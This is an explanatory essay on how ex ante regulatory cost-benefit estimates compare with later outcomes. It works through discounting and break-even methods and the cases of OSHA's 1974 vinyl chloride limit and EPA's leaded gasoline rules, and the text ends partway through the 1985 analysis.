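# Retrospective tests of cost-benefit analysis: how regulatory estimates compared with outcomes

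## How estimates for a rule are made and later checked

Cost-benefit analysis is a way of judging a decision by adding up its expected gains and losses in money and comparing the totals. US federal agencies use it for major regulations, such as limits on air pollution or on toxic chemicals in the workplace, and publish the result as a regulatory impact analysis. The figures in it are called ex ante estimates because analysts make them before the rule takes effect. Years later, researchers can produce ex post estimates of the same rule's costs and benefits, based on what happened.

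Interest in comparing estimates with outcomes comes largely from a dispute over how much weight cost-benefit analysis should carry. Supporters describe it as a neutral tool that favours neither regulation nor deregulation. In *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions*, Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey (2005) tested this claim by asking whether environmental decisions that now look like successes would have passed under today's methods. They studied the removal of lead from gasoline, the decision not to dam the Grand Canyon, and the 1974 workplace limit on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic. They concluded that the method would have given the wrong answer in all three cases. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how analysts make such estimates and which figures one compares afterwards.

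### The legal requirement

Many of the rules in dispute were issued before agencies had to analyze costs and benefits. Before 1981, economic studies of US regulations dealt mainly with inflation, employment and the profits of the affected industry. On February 17, 1981, President Reagan issued Executive Order 12291, which required agencies to assess the benefits and costs of every major rule, and of the alternatives to it, before proposing it. A rule was major chiefly if it was expected to cost more than $100 million a year. As Harrington and Morgenstern (2004) recount in *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, the order also assigned review of these assessments to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office.

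President Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866 but kept most of the procedure. Benefits no longer had to "outweigh" costs but only to "justify" them, which makes it easier to adopt a rule whose measured benefits are lower than its costs. Agencies must still quantify benefits and costs as far as feasible, according to *Statutory and Executive Directives for Conducting Economic Analyses* (2024), a chapter of the Environmental Protection Agency's handbook for its analysts.

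An executive order cannot override a statute, and Congress based many health laws on something other than weighing costs against benefits. The law that governs the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires it to set exposure limits at the level that industry can feasibly meet. The Clean Air Act bars EPA from considering costs when it sets standards for outdoor air quality, although the agency still prepares impact analyses for those standards. For some of the best-known rules, then, the regulator never had to reach a cost-benefit verdict, and later scholars reconstructed one.

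### From plants and exposures to quantities

Every estimate starts from a baseline, which is what would have happened without the rule. The rule's effect is the difference between that baseline and what happens with the rule, which may differ from the change between before and after. If an industry was already replacing its dirtiest equipment, some of the improvement and spending that follow a rule would have happened anyway.

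In a hypothetical case, a regulator proposes to reduce workers' exposure to a carcinogen at 50 plants. Each plant would have to install equipment that costs $2 million and lasts ten years, and spend $100,000 a year to run it. Together these expenses make up the compliance cost. Analysts usually take the cost per plant from engineering studies of a typical "model" plant and multiply it by the number of plants. They routinely count capital and operating spending but leave out most indirect costs.

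On the health side, analysts need the number of people exposed, the fall in their exposure, and the extra risk that each unit of exposure carries. Suppose the 50 plants employ 10,000 workers, the rule lowers average exposure from 10 parts per million to 2, and each part per million adds 1 in 20,000 to a worker's yearly risk of contracting a fatal cancer. Then:

Deaths avoided = 10,000 × 8 × 1/20,000 = 4 for each year of lower exposure.

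The risk per unit of exposure is often the least certain number in the calculation. Researchers may have measured it only in animals, or only at doses far above those the rule would allow.

### The value of a statistical life

To compare four deaths with a sum of money, analysts use the value of a statistical life. They usually infer it from what people accept or pay for small changes in risk. If 100,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of death for $100 more in annual pay, together they accept $10 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This value applies to small risks spread over many people, not to the certain death of a particular person.

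The value of a statistical life used in these analyses has changed a great deal. In the early 1970s, a government estimate based mostly on lost earnings was about $200,000. By the late 1990s, EPA was using $4.8 million in 1990 dollars, based largely on wage differences between more and less dangerous jobs, a method that was not yet common in the early 1970s. Ackerman and colleagues converted the EPA value to 1974 dollars and got $1.81 million, nine times the earlier estimate, so a reconstruction of a 1970s decision can come out very differently depending on which value is used. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

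Ackerman and colleagues also reject cost-benefit analysis altogether, because they believe money cannot meaningfully express the worth of a life saved. But in their article they set that objection aside and try to show that the method fails by its own standards.

### Discounting and the yearly charge

Costs tend to come early and health benefits late, particularly with cancer, which may appear decades after exposure. Analysts therefore convert future sums to present values by means of a discount rate. EPA's *Discounting Future Benefits and Costs* (2024) gives two reasons: people prefer to consume now rather than later, and money invested today yields more later. With B for benefits, C for costs, r for the yearly discount rate and t for the number of years ahead:

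Net benefit in year t = B(t) − C(t)

Present value of a sum X due in t years = X / (1 + r)^t

Net present value = the sum, over all years, of [B(t) − C(t)] / (1 + r)^t

Analysts often prefer a yearly figure to a single total. For that they spread a capital cost K over the n years that the equipment lasts, as a lender would spread a loan over equal year-end payments:

Yearly charge = K × r(1 + r)^n / [(1 + r)^n − 1]

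The rule's yearly cost is the sum of this charge and operating costs for each plant, multiplied by the number of plants. At a 7% rate, the $2 million of equipment comes to about $285,000 a year. Operating costs bring that to about $385,000 per plant, or $19.2 million for all 50 plants.

For the benefits, suppose that the cancers would have killed workers 20 years after the exposure, and take $10 million as the value of a statistical life. Four deaths avoided are worth $40 million when they would have occurred, and considerably less in present value. The same rule, with the same forecasts, passes at a rate of 3% and fails at 7%:

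| | 3% discount rate | 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $16.7 million | $19.2 million |
| Present value of four deaths avoided | $22.1 million | $10.3 million |
| Net benefit | +$5.4 million | −$8.9 million |
| Deaths avoided needed to break even | 3.0 | 7.4 |

The choice of discount rate matters more when a benefit is further in the future. EPA calculates that a benefit of $5 billion in 30 years is worth $3.71 billion today at 1%, $2.06 billion at 3%, $657 million at 7% and $287 million at 10%. The agency also insists that analysts use the same rate for costs and benefits, because they could justify almost any policy if they were free to use two.

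Governments choose the discount rate and sometimes change it. In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies on regulatory analysis, and set a default rate of 2.0%. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the April draft had proposed 1.7%. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, notes that the government rescinded the revision in January 2025 and returned to the 2003 version. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, which covers a 2025 order on deregulation, applies 7% to the costs and savings it records. A benefit 20 years away keeps 67% of its value at 2% and 26% at 7%.

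### Break-even analysis

Sometimes the analyst knows the cost but has no usable estimate of the benefit. Break-even analysis turns the calculation around and asks how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to cover its cost. If lives saved are the only benefit:

Deaths avoided needed = yearly cost / (value of a statistical life × discount factor)

The discount factor is 1 / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate and t is the delay between exposure and death. In the example at 7%, the rule would have to prevent 7.4 deaths for each year of lower exposure. A reader can then judge whether that number is plausible. Ackerman and colleagues used this approach for vinyl chloride because OSHA could not say in 1974 how many workers the gas would kill.

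The result reflects only the benefits included in the analysis. If the substance also causes nonfatal illness or harms people who live near the plants, the rule needs fewer avoided deaths than the formula gives. Analysts commonly leave out effects they cannot quantify, so any benefits among them count as zero in the total.

In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", and a spokesperson told Axios that leaving out the dollar value did not mean ignoring the health effect (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that EPA had used these peer-reviewed methods for decades. A wide range would convey the real uncertainty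 in the estimates, whereas omitting the value leaves readers to compare a cost in dollars with a benefit that has no number.

### Why the later figure is also an estimate

Both the ex ante and ex post figures for a rule are estimates, as Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) explain in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. Before a rule takes effect, analysts have to model the world both with and without it. Afterwards they can observe the world with the rule, but they still have to model the world without it, and two careful researchers may construct that baseline differently.

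Electronic fuel injection in cars is an example of a technology whose cost is hard to attribute to a single set of rules. It spread from a few high-performance cars to the whole US industry during the 1980s and helped manufacturers meet the emission limits that followed the 1970 Clean Air Act. It also saved fuel while the government was enforcing fuel-economy standards, and buyers might have wanted it anyway. Harrington and Morgenstern report that analysts were still arguing in 2004 about how much of its cost to attribute to the pollution rules. Researchers also need to know what firms actually spent, which firms often keep private.

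Even with an agreed baseline, "the cost" of a rule may mean the total cost, the cost per plant or the cost per unit of pollution removed. Harrington and colleagues imagine a rule for 100 plants that each emit 100 units of pollution a day. The regulator expects each plant to cut its emissions to 25 units at a cost of $200,000, for a total of $20 million, or about $2,667 per unit removed. In fact, there are 200 plants, each emitted only 50 units before the rule, and compliance costs $100,000 per plant. The total is still $20 million, but the cost per plant is half the forecast and the cost per unit removed is $4,000, which is 50% above it. People could therefore cite the same rule as evidence that regulators overestimate costs or that they underestimate them.

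Cost per plant and cost per unit of pollution removed are both unit costs. A quantity error is a wrong figure for the number of plants or the amount of pollution the rule removes. Quantity errors affect both cost and benefit estimates, because a rule that removes less pollution than expected usually delivers less benefit as well.

### Three separate tests

People who say that an analysis was right or wrong may have any of three tests in mind.

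- The accuracy test compares an ex ante estimate with the ex post estimate of the same quantity, such as cost per plant or deaths avoided.
- The approval test goes back to the date of the decision. On the information of that time, would expected benefits have exceeded expected costs?
- The hindsight test relies on what researchers know now. Do the rule's benefits, as best anyone can reconstruct them, exceed its costs?

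A rule can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. At a 7% discount rate, the invented carcinogen limit fails the approval test, with yearly costs of $19.2 million against benefits of $10.3 million. But the equipment might turn out to cost $1 million per plant instead of $2 million, and the substance might prove twice as dangerous as estimated from the early studies. The yearly cost would then be $12.1 million and the benefit $20.7 million, so the rule would pass the hindsight test.

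In 1997 EPA put the benefits of the Clean Air Act's first 20 years at about forty times the costs. At that ratio, a cost forecast could have been several times too high or too low without changing the decision. It is less clear that the act would have passed a cost-benefit test before it was adopted. Ackerman and colleagues point out that a very large part of the benefits EPA counted came from reducing fine particles, whose full harm scientists did not know until many years after the act took effect.

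The approval test also doesn't specify which period's methods to use. Ackerman and colleagues mostly apply today's methods, including the modern value of a statistical life, to the data of the time, because they want to know how earlier rules would have fared under current practice. A historian who wanted to know what an agency would have concluded in 1974 would use the values and discount rates of 1974, and might well get a result less favorable to the rule.

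A rule that fails the approval test and passes the hindsight test counts against the analysis, but it does not by itself show that the method is biased, because any method will sometimes give wrong answers when the evidence is thin. Showing bias requires a set of decisions chosen without regard to how they turned out, with most of the errors in the same direction. Ackerman and colleagues chose three decisions that they already considered successes.

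## Vinyl chloride: would the 1974 workplace limit have passed?

On October 4, 1974, OSHA lowered the limit on vinyl chloride in US workplace air from a ceiling of 500 parts per million (ppm) to an eight-hour average of 1 ppm. It published no cost-benefit analysis, and its statute did not require one. Ackerman and colleagues later calculated that, to justify its expected cost, the limit would have had to prevent far more deaths than OSHA could have shown. They also argue that later evidence proved OSHA right. Their calculation holds under most changes in the assumptions, but their claim about the later evidence is harder to establish than they suggest, because the deaths that alarmed regulators came from exposures long before the limit.

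### What OSHA knew

In 1974 about 1,500 people worked in the plants that made vinyl chloride and about 5,000 in the 37 plants that turned it into PVC resin, according to *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (Clark, 1975), the federal appeals court decision that upheld the limit. Fabricators then heated the resin and shaped it into pipe, flooring and packaging. Heating released some unreacted vinyl chloride gas trapped in the resin, so fabrication workers breathed it too. According to OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974), fabricators employed well over 95% of all exposed workers, but most fabricators could already meet a limit of 1 ppm.

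Warnings about vinyl chloride went back 25 years. A Soviet study in 1949 found liver damage in 15 of 45 workers exposed to it. Scientists at Dow Chemical found liver abnormalities in rats and rabbits at 100 ppm in the late 1950s, and in 1961 Dow recommended a limit of 50 ppm, which the industry did not adopt. By January 1973, European experiments had produced liver and kidney tumors in rats at 250 ppm. The companies kept that result from US health officials until July.

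In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that only 20 to 30 people a year developed nationwide. Other companies soon reported deaths too, and by October OSHA knew of at least 13 confirmed cases among exposed employees. The PVC workers among them had died at an average age of 48.5, according to Key (1974), in *NIOSH testimony to DOL on proposed permanent standard for vinyl chloride*. Key directed the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute.

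On April 5 OSHA issued an emergency limit of 50 ppm. Within days it learned of an experiment, paid for by the chemical industry's trade association, in which a laboratory had exposed 200 mice to the same level for seven hours a day, five days a week. After about seven months two had angiosarcoma of the liver, and after eleven months 100 had died. The researchers examined 36 of the dead animals and found liver tumors in 12, lung tumors in 21 and skin tumors in 9.

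In May OSHA proposed to allow "no detectable level" of the gas, as measured by a method sensitive to 1 ppm. The industry objected that no plant could comply. The final rule limited the average to 1 ppm and allowed peaks of up to 5 ppm for 15 minutes. This was easier to meet than the proposal, which would have required plants to keep their averages well below 1 ppm so that levels never exceeded it.

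OSHA still had no dose-response curve for people, a formula linking the amount of exposure to the added risk. Rats and mice developed more tumors at higher doses, but no experiment had produced results below 50 ppm. The known cancers had taken about 20 years to appear, and investigators had not yet located roughly three-quarters of the workers with the longest exposure. Dow submitted a study of 335 employees that found no cancer at exposures under 200 ppm. OSHA gave it little weight because the group was small and lacked many of the workers exposed for more than 20 years. The agency concluded that nobody could identify a safe level, and chose the lowest limit it believed industry could reach in time.

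### Where the cost forecast came from

OSHA did not estimate the cost itself. It commissioned a study from Foster D. Snell, a consulting firm, which delivered its final report only weeks before the rule came out. Firestone Plastics Company's *Brief for Petitioners-Intervenor*, which Firestone and Union Carbide filed in their attempt to overturn the rule, gives Snell's figures for the capital cost to PVC plants:

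| Exposure level | Capital cost |
|---|---|
| 50 ppm ceiling | $49.4 million |
| 15–25 ppm average, 25–40 ppm ceiling | $99.1 million |
| 10–15 ppm average, 15–25 ppm ceiling | $229 million |
| "No detectable level" | $856 million |

The last figure, $856 million, differs from the others because it came from a company that opposed the rule. Firestone had paid an engineering firm to estimate the cost of changes at its own two PVC plants. Snell extended that analysis to the whole industry and put the result in a footnote, describing the level as infeasible. The figure applied to a stricter limit than the one OSHA adopted. Snell gave no estimate of its own for 1 ppm.

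Ackerman and colleagues start from a cost forecast of $1 billion, which they took from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995). The office, which did research for Congress, attributed the figure to OSHA's consultant and said it covered new equipment, replacement of lost capacity and extra operating expenses. The only source Ackerman and colleagues could find for it was the $856 million in the footnote, perhaps rounded up or with operating costs added. If they are right, the best-known forecast in this case is based on Firestone's numbers.

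Another of Snell's figures suggests that $1 billion was not excessive by the standards of the time. Snell expected the "no detectable" level to raise the price of vinyl chloride from 7.41 to 12.71 cents a pound. Applied to the 5.2 billion pounds that Clark gives as yearly US supply, that increase comes to about $276 million a year, not counting any cost to the PVC plants. A price rise is only a rough guide to cost, and this one is again for the stricter proposal.

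Much larger figures also circulated in 1974. *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened*, an August article in the trade magazine *Electronic Packaging and Production*, reported that the country could lose $65 billion to $90 billion of production a year and 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs. The figures came from Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that the plastics industry's trade association had hired. They are estimates of the losses if every PVC resin plant in the country shut at once and customers could find almost no substitutes in the first year, not of the cost of complying with any limit.

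Arthur D. Little used an input-output model, which traces how a loss of supply in one industry reduces production in the industries that buy from it. Such models can turn a modest shortage into a very large total. Arthur D. Little's *United States petrochemical industry impact analysis* estimates that a 15% fall in organic chemical output would lead to a loss of $65 billion to $70 billion a year and 1.6 to 1.8 million jobs. For PVC, the result depended on the assumption that the plants would close, and the industry soon changed its position on that. The Manufacturing Chemists' Association had said that anything below 50 ppm would mean "liquidation of a major industry", as quoted in Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, a page on a campaign website. By that summer's hearings, the PVC producers were offering to meet an average of 10 ppm by October 1976.

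### The break-even calculation

Ackerman and colleagues treat the $1 billion as a capital cost and turn it into a yearly charge. They use Snell's own terms, which were 12% interest over ten years:

Yearly charge = $1 billion × 0.12(1.12)^10 / [(1.12)^10 − 1] = $177 million

The charge on $856 million would be about $151 million. They allow for operating costs and settle on "a very rough estimate" of $200 million a year. This may count some operating costs twice, since the Office of Technology Assessment describes the $1 billion as already including them.

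They then divide by the value of a statistical life. With EPA's figure from the late 1990s, converted to 1974 dollars:

Deaths avoided needed = $200 million / $1.81 million = 110 a year

With the $200,000 that the government used in the early 1970s, the answer is 1,000 a year. Discounting over the roughly 20 years that the cancers take to appear raises both numbers. The table gives the results before rounding:

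| Discount rate for benefits | Deaths needed a year at $1.81 million | Deaths needed a year at $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 1,000 |
| 3% | 200 | 1,806 |
| 7% | 428 | 3,870 |
| 10% | 743 | 6,727 |

OSHA could not have come near any of these numbers by counting known victims. The 13 known deaths were a cumulative total, and the first three Goodrich deaths had occurred over more than two years. Even preventing 13 deaths a year, at $1.81 million each and with no discounting, would have been worth $23.5 million against a cost of $200 million.

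Ackerman and colleagues overstate their case with one comparison. They say that 1,000 deaths a year would be one in seven of the industry's workers, and that at 10% the rule would need to save the entire workforce of about 7,000 every year. But the 7,000 includes only the people who made the gas and the resin. If fabricators employed over 95% of exposed workers, the rule covered at least 130,000 people. Two of the 13 reported deaths were among fabrication workers. Even so, a thousand deaths a year would have been far more than the evidence supported.

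An analyst could also have extrapolated from the mice, as one would probably try to do under current practice. In early 1974 average exposure in several Goodrich PVC plants was 35 to 40 ppm, about three-quarters of what the mice breathed. At least 6% of all the mice, and 33% of those examined after death, had liver tumors. If risk is proportional to exposure, and eleven months for a mouse equal a 40-year career for a worker, the 6,500 production workers would have developed between 7 and 41 liver tumors a year. Adding lung tumors at the higher of the two rates brings the total to about 112 a year, just enough for the limit to break even without discounting.

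That calculation is crude, and it counts some mice twice because several had more than one kind of tumor. But it shows how much the verdict depends on whether the analyst extrapolates from the animal evidence. Ackerman and colleagues assume the analyst would have left such benefits out. An analyst who did so extrapolate could have reported anything from a clear failure to a borderline pass, although at a discount rate of 3% or more even the highest estimate falls well short of passing.

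### Using one discount rate

Carlin, an economist at EPA, objects to this reconstruction in *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005). Carlin calls the 12% discount rate for costs excessive and points out that Ackerman and colleagues discount the benefits at other rates. The objection is correct as a matter of method, and EPA's guidance also requires a single rate.

The effect is easy to check. The table below keeps the $1 billion of capital, the ten-year life and the remaining $23 million a year for operating costs, and applies a single rate to both sides, with $1.81 million for each life:

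| Single discount rate | Yearly cost | Deaths needed a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $123 million | 68 |
| 3% | $140 million | 140 |
| 7% | $165 million | 354 |
| 10% | $186 million | 690 |
| 12% | $200 million | 1,066 |

At 3%, the correction lowers the number of deaths the limit must prevent to pass from 200 a year to 140, and at 10% it makes little difference. If 12% is the right rate for the equipment, it should also apply to the deaths, and the limit would then have to prevent more than 1,000 a year. Mixing the rates made the limit look somewhat worse than using 3% for both would, and much better than using 12% for both. Given the deaths known in 1974, the limit fails every version of the test.

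Carlin accepts that a cost-benefit analysis done in 1974 might well have been unfavorable to the limit, because the cost estimates were so high and OSHA knew so little about the benefits.

### Whether a looser limit would have passed

If the 1 ppm limit had failed a cost-benefit test, regulators might still have set a looser one, because agencies are supposed to compare alternatives. Ackerman and colleagues argue that looser limits, including a 50 ppm ceiling, would also have looked too expensive, but Snell's figures leave some doubt about that.

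The $49.4 million capital cost of a 50 ppm ceiling in PVC plants comes to $8.7 million a year on Snell's terms, before running costs. At the 10–15 ppm level, Snell's yearly cost for PVC plants was $87 million, slightly more than double the capital charge alone. The same ratio puts the 50 ppm ceiling at about $19 million a year. At the modern value of life, the ceiling would have had to prevent ten deaths a year to cover that cost without discounting, or 19 with discounting at 3%. Including plants that made the gas itself would raise these figures somewhat. With 13 cases already confirmed and most of the long-exposed workers not yet located, an analyst using the modern value could have defended the 50 ppm ceiling. At $200,000 a life, the ceiling would have had to prevent more than 90 deaths a year and would have failed.

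Regulators would then have had to justify the step from 50 ppm to 1 ppm separately, at a cost of about $180 million a year and with 100 more deaths avoided. So a strict cost-benefit test in 1974 would most likely have made the emergency limit permanent, even though mice were getting cancer at that concentration.

### What compliance cost

Vinyl chloride became a stock example of overestimated costs because compliance cost much less than forecast. It is the first case named in *Not Too Costly, After All*, a 2004 report by Ruth Ruttenberg and Associates for the advocacy group Public Citizen. The Office of Technology Assessment put actual spending at $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of the forecast, and found that the main industries complied fully within 18 months. Production capacity fell slightly, with hardly any sign of financial strain.

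Ackerman and colleagues also cite a 1978 Wharton School study by Herbert Northrup and colleagues, which found that the industry had spent $20 million a year in the four years after the rule. They describe this as a tenth of the prediction. A former Labor Department economist put the actual cost at 7% of the forecast.

These results are closer together than "a quarter", "a tenth" and "7%" suggest. The Office of Technology Assessment's quarter compares total cost with a total forecast of $1 billion, while the tenth compares yearly cost with a yearly forecast of $200 million that Ackerman and colleagues derived. Spread over ten years without interest, $228 million to $278 million is $23 million to $28 million a year, not far from Northrup's $20 million. At 12% interest it is $40 million to $49 million a year, roughly twice as much. The 7% may also come from Northrup's estimate, since $20 million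 a year for four years is $80 million, or 8% of $1 billion. All these results put the cost far below the forecast, but a fourfold error and a tenfold error have different consequences for whether the rule's benefits exceed its cost.

Most of the methods plants used were already known. Foster D. Snell, Inc.'s *Appendices to Preliminary Report* (1974) describes automatic cleaning systems, which meant workers needed to climb into the reactors less often, and much larger reactors with fewer places to leak. At one new plant in Oklahoma City, four large reactors did the work of more than 30 small ones. Workers had to enter them about once every 30 days, compared with every four or five days at an older plant.

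Nobody foresaw a new process for "stripping", the step in which a plant removes unreacted vinyl chloride from the resin. Stripping was already a normal part of production, but within a year of the rule a company was selling a much better version. The new process improved the manufacture of the resin and reduced exposure. It also left less gas in the resin to escape when fabricators heated it.

Vinyl chloride that does not escape can be made into PVC. The large-reactor plant turned about 98% of its vinyl chloride into PVC, against 91% to 95% in plants with small reactors. At the 1974 price, each percentage point of yield across the US supply was worth about $3.9 million a year. Some of the spending that followed the rule therefore paid for itself, and firms might have spent part of that money anyway.

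The rule's wording also kept costs down. OSHA required plants to install whatever controls were feasible and to use respirators where exposure still exceeded the limit, and it set no deadline for reaching 1 ppm by engineering alone. Snell estimated that maintaining respirators would cost $900 per worker a year, or about $6 million for all 6,500 production workers. The $856 million, by contrast, was for trying to rebuild plants until the gas was undetectable.

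The Office of Technology Assessment cautions against using this case to judge OSHA's later estimates. From the late 1970s, OSHA analyzed costs in more detail and gave companies and unions an earlier chance to challenge its figures.

### Whether the limit pays in hindsight

With actual costs in place of the forecast, the number of deaths needed falls sharply. The table again uses $1.81 million per life and a 20-year delay, and it spreads the Office of Technology Assessment's total over ten years at the same rate that applies to the benefits:

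| Cost estimate | No discounting | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million a year | 11 | 20 | 43 |
| $228–278 million in total | 13–15 | 27–33 | 69–85 |

Ackerman and colleagues cite a 1987 study that counted 99 cases of angiosarcoma caused by vinyl chloride between 1974 and 1982, or 11 a year. This equals the lowest number in the table. They do not say which countries the study covered. The costs in the table are for US industry alone, so if the study included cases from other countries, the comparable US figure was below 11 a year.

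A more serious problem with using these cases is that the limit could not have prevented them. With a delay of about 20 years, cancers that appeared between 1974 and 1982 came mostly from exposures in the 1950s and early 1960s. Nor could the limit have prevented most of the 150 to 300 further cases that the 1987 study projected from exposures before 1974. The deaths it did prevent would have occurred from about the mid-1990s onward, and their number depends on how much gas workers would have breathed after 1974 without the limit.

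Exposure was already falling when OSHA acted. Goodrich told the hearing that it had cut average levels in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months. If the right baseline is the 10 ppm that the industry offered, the final rule's benefits come only from the reduction from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. If we assume, for illustration, that the 11 deaths a year came from average exposures of 200 ppm and that risk is proportional to exposure, that 9 ppm cut would prevent about half a death a year. This baseline would also exclude much of the cost, since the industry would have paid to reach 10 ppm anyway. But the producers made their offer after OSHA had proposed a stricter rule, and it is doubtful that they would have gone as far without that pressure.

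The benefits are also higher because the limit is still in force and protects workers in a much larger industry than the one OSHA regulated. *Vinyl Chloride The Poison That Makes The Plastic* (2024), a report critical of the industry, says US output of vinyl chloride grew from 6.8 billion pounds in 1974 to more than 18 billion in 2021. OSHA's 2025 proposal, *Vinyl Chloride*, would only remove duplicate wording about respirators.

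Angiosarcoma is also unlikely to be the only harm. Ackerman and colleagues list studies that linked vinyl chloride to birth defects near PVC plants (1976), angiosarcoma among people who lived near plants (1977), brain and lung cancers (1980), and other liver tumors among Italian workers (1990). They do not estimate how many deaths these findings imply. At $20 million a year and a 3% rate, the rule would need to prevent only nine deaths from other causes, in addition to 11 from angiosarcoma, to break even.

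Carlin expects that an analysis with current data would be "probably favorable", which seems likely if exposures would otherwise have stayed near their early-1970s levels. It is much less clear that the last step, from the industry's 10 ppm to OSHA's 1 ppm, was worth its cost, and neither Carlin nor Ackerman and colleagues estimate that step separately.

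## Leaded gasoline: the 1973 and 1985 decisions

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis almost always cite the removal of lead from US gasoline as proof that the method can lead to stricter regulation. In 1985 EPA cut the lead allowed in leaded gasoline by about 90%, after its economists estimated that the benefits would be many times larger than the costs. But a 1973 rule, which EPA adopted without quantifying the benefits, had already set refiners on course to remove about 80% of the lead they were using. Ackerman and colleagues argue that the 1985 analysis came late, and that EPA could not have done it if the agency had waited for such an analysis before acting in 1973. The 1985 rule passes a cost-benefit test under most assumptions. The 1973 rule passes clearly in hindsight, but the result of a test done in 1973 would have depended on the analyst's assumptions.

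### The 1973 rule

Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in 1923 as a cheap way to raise octane, which lets an engine run at higher compression without knocking. Workers who made the additive soon fell ill, and fifteen died. The Surgeon General gave a panel of experts seven months to study the danger to the public. The panel found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease. For decades afterwards, the industry paid for most of the research, and its leading medical adviser maintained that the lead levels common in Americans were normal. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that these levels were far above pre-industrial ones.

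In 1970 Congress told EPA to regulate any fuel additive that "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency had trouble showing how much harm came from gasoline, because people also take in lead from food and old paint, and lead in the blood has the same effect whatever its source. The appeals court ruling that upheld the 1973 rule, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 1976), sets out what EPA knew. Cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Everyone had some lead in their blood, typically 10 to 40 micrograms per 100 grams, and symptoms of poisoning could appear at 50 to 60. The manufacturers disputed how much of the lead in the air reached the blood. EPA conceded in January 1973 that the studies were not "conclusive evidence that airborne lead by itself is a current public health problem".

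The final rule, issued that November, limited the average lead content of all the gasoline a refinery made, leaded and unleaded together, and lowered the limit in steps. Gasoline in the early 1970s contained about 2.4 grams of lead per gallon, and large refineries had to reach 0.5 grams by 1979. EPA (1973) expected the rule to cost the oil industry up to $75 million, or less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. The two figures are consistent only if the $75 million is a yearly cost.

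The 80% figure comes from the fall in average lead content from 2.4 to 0.5 grams per gallon, but the health rule did not cause all of that fall. A separate rule required gas stations to offer unleaded gasoline from July 1974, because lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean the exhaust of newer cars. As those cars replaced older ones, average lead content would have fallen anyway. EPA's proposals allow a rough estimate of how far. In January 1973 the agency proposed a limit of 1.25 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline, which it then converted into an average of 0.5 grams for all gasoline without changing the total amount of lead. The two limits are equivalent if leaded gasoline makes up 40% of sales. With that share and no health rule, the average would have been about 0.96 grams (40% of 2.4). Roughly three-quarters of the expected fall would therefore have happened without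 the health rule, provided that refiners would not have put more lead in each leaded gallon.

The manufacturers sued, arguing that EPA needed proof of actual harm. The court held that a "significant risk of harm" was enough.

### The survey, Needleman's study and the politics of 1982

Two studies then changed what analysts could estimate. The second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES II) measured lead in the blood of a representative sample of Americans between 1976 and 1980, while refiners were cutting the use of lead in gasoline. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on IQ and verbal tests and that teachers rated their behavior as worse. Researchers with industry funding accused Needleman of scientific misconduct, but he was later cleared.

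In February 1982 the Reagan administration's EPA proposed to delay the deadline for small refineries and asked for comments on relaxing the rule for large ones. After a public outcry, the agency tightened the rule. From late 1982 the limit was 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline. This replaced an average over all gasoline, which would have let refiners put more lead in each leaded gallon as sales of leaded gasoline declined. Small refiners got a temporary limit of 1.90 grams, according to Judge Wald's 1983 opinion in a case they brought.

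William Ruckelshaus returned to lead EPA in 1983, and the new deputy administrator, Alvin Alm, asked the agency's economists to analyze further cuts in lead. Albert Nichols, one of the economists, later recalled that EPA's leaders wanted to show their approach was not "just a sophisticated way of saying 'no'" to regulation. Ackerman and colleagues think this support from EPA's leaders partly explains the analysis's results.

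### How the 1985 analysis worked

In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) analyzed lowering the lead limit from 1.10 grams per leaded gallon to 0.50 in July 1985 and 0.10 in January 1986. To estimate the cost, they used a Department of Energy model that finds the cheapest way for US refineries to make a given set of fuels. They ran it with the old limit and with the new one, and took the difference in cost. If the model overstated refiners' flexibility, the error would affect both runs and largely cancel out. The estimated cost was $608 million for 1986, falling to $441 million by 1992 as older cars left the road.

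The next step was to link lead in gasoline with lead in blood. Analysts usually have to trace a pollutant from its source through air, dust and food into the body. NHANES II let EPA skip those steps and compare blood lead directly with the amount of lead refiners had used in the preceding month. Controlling for age, income, diet, smoking, region and other factors, Schwartz and colleagues estimated:

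Change in blood lead = 2.14 micrograms per deciliter for every 100 metric tons of gasoline lead used per day

Lead use in gasoline averaged 426 tons a day during the survey, so gasoline accounted for about 9 micrograms per deciliter, more than half of the lead in an average American's blood.

Lead use and blood lead were both falling in those years, and two falling trends can match by chance, so EPA's economists tested for this in several ways.

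- Blood lead also rose every summer, when people drive more, and the same coefficient explained both the summer rise and the long decline.
- Lead used in the previous month predicted blood lead best, and lead from two months earlier had half the effect. This fits the 30 days or so in which the body clears half the lead in the blood.
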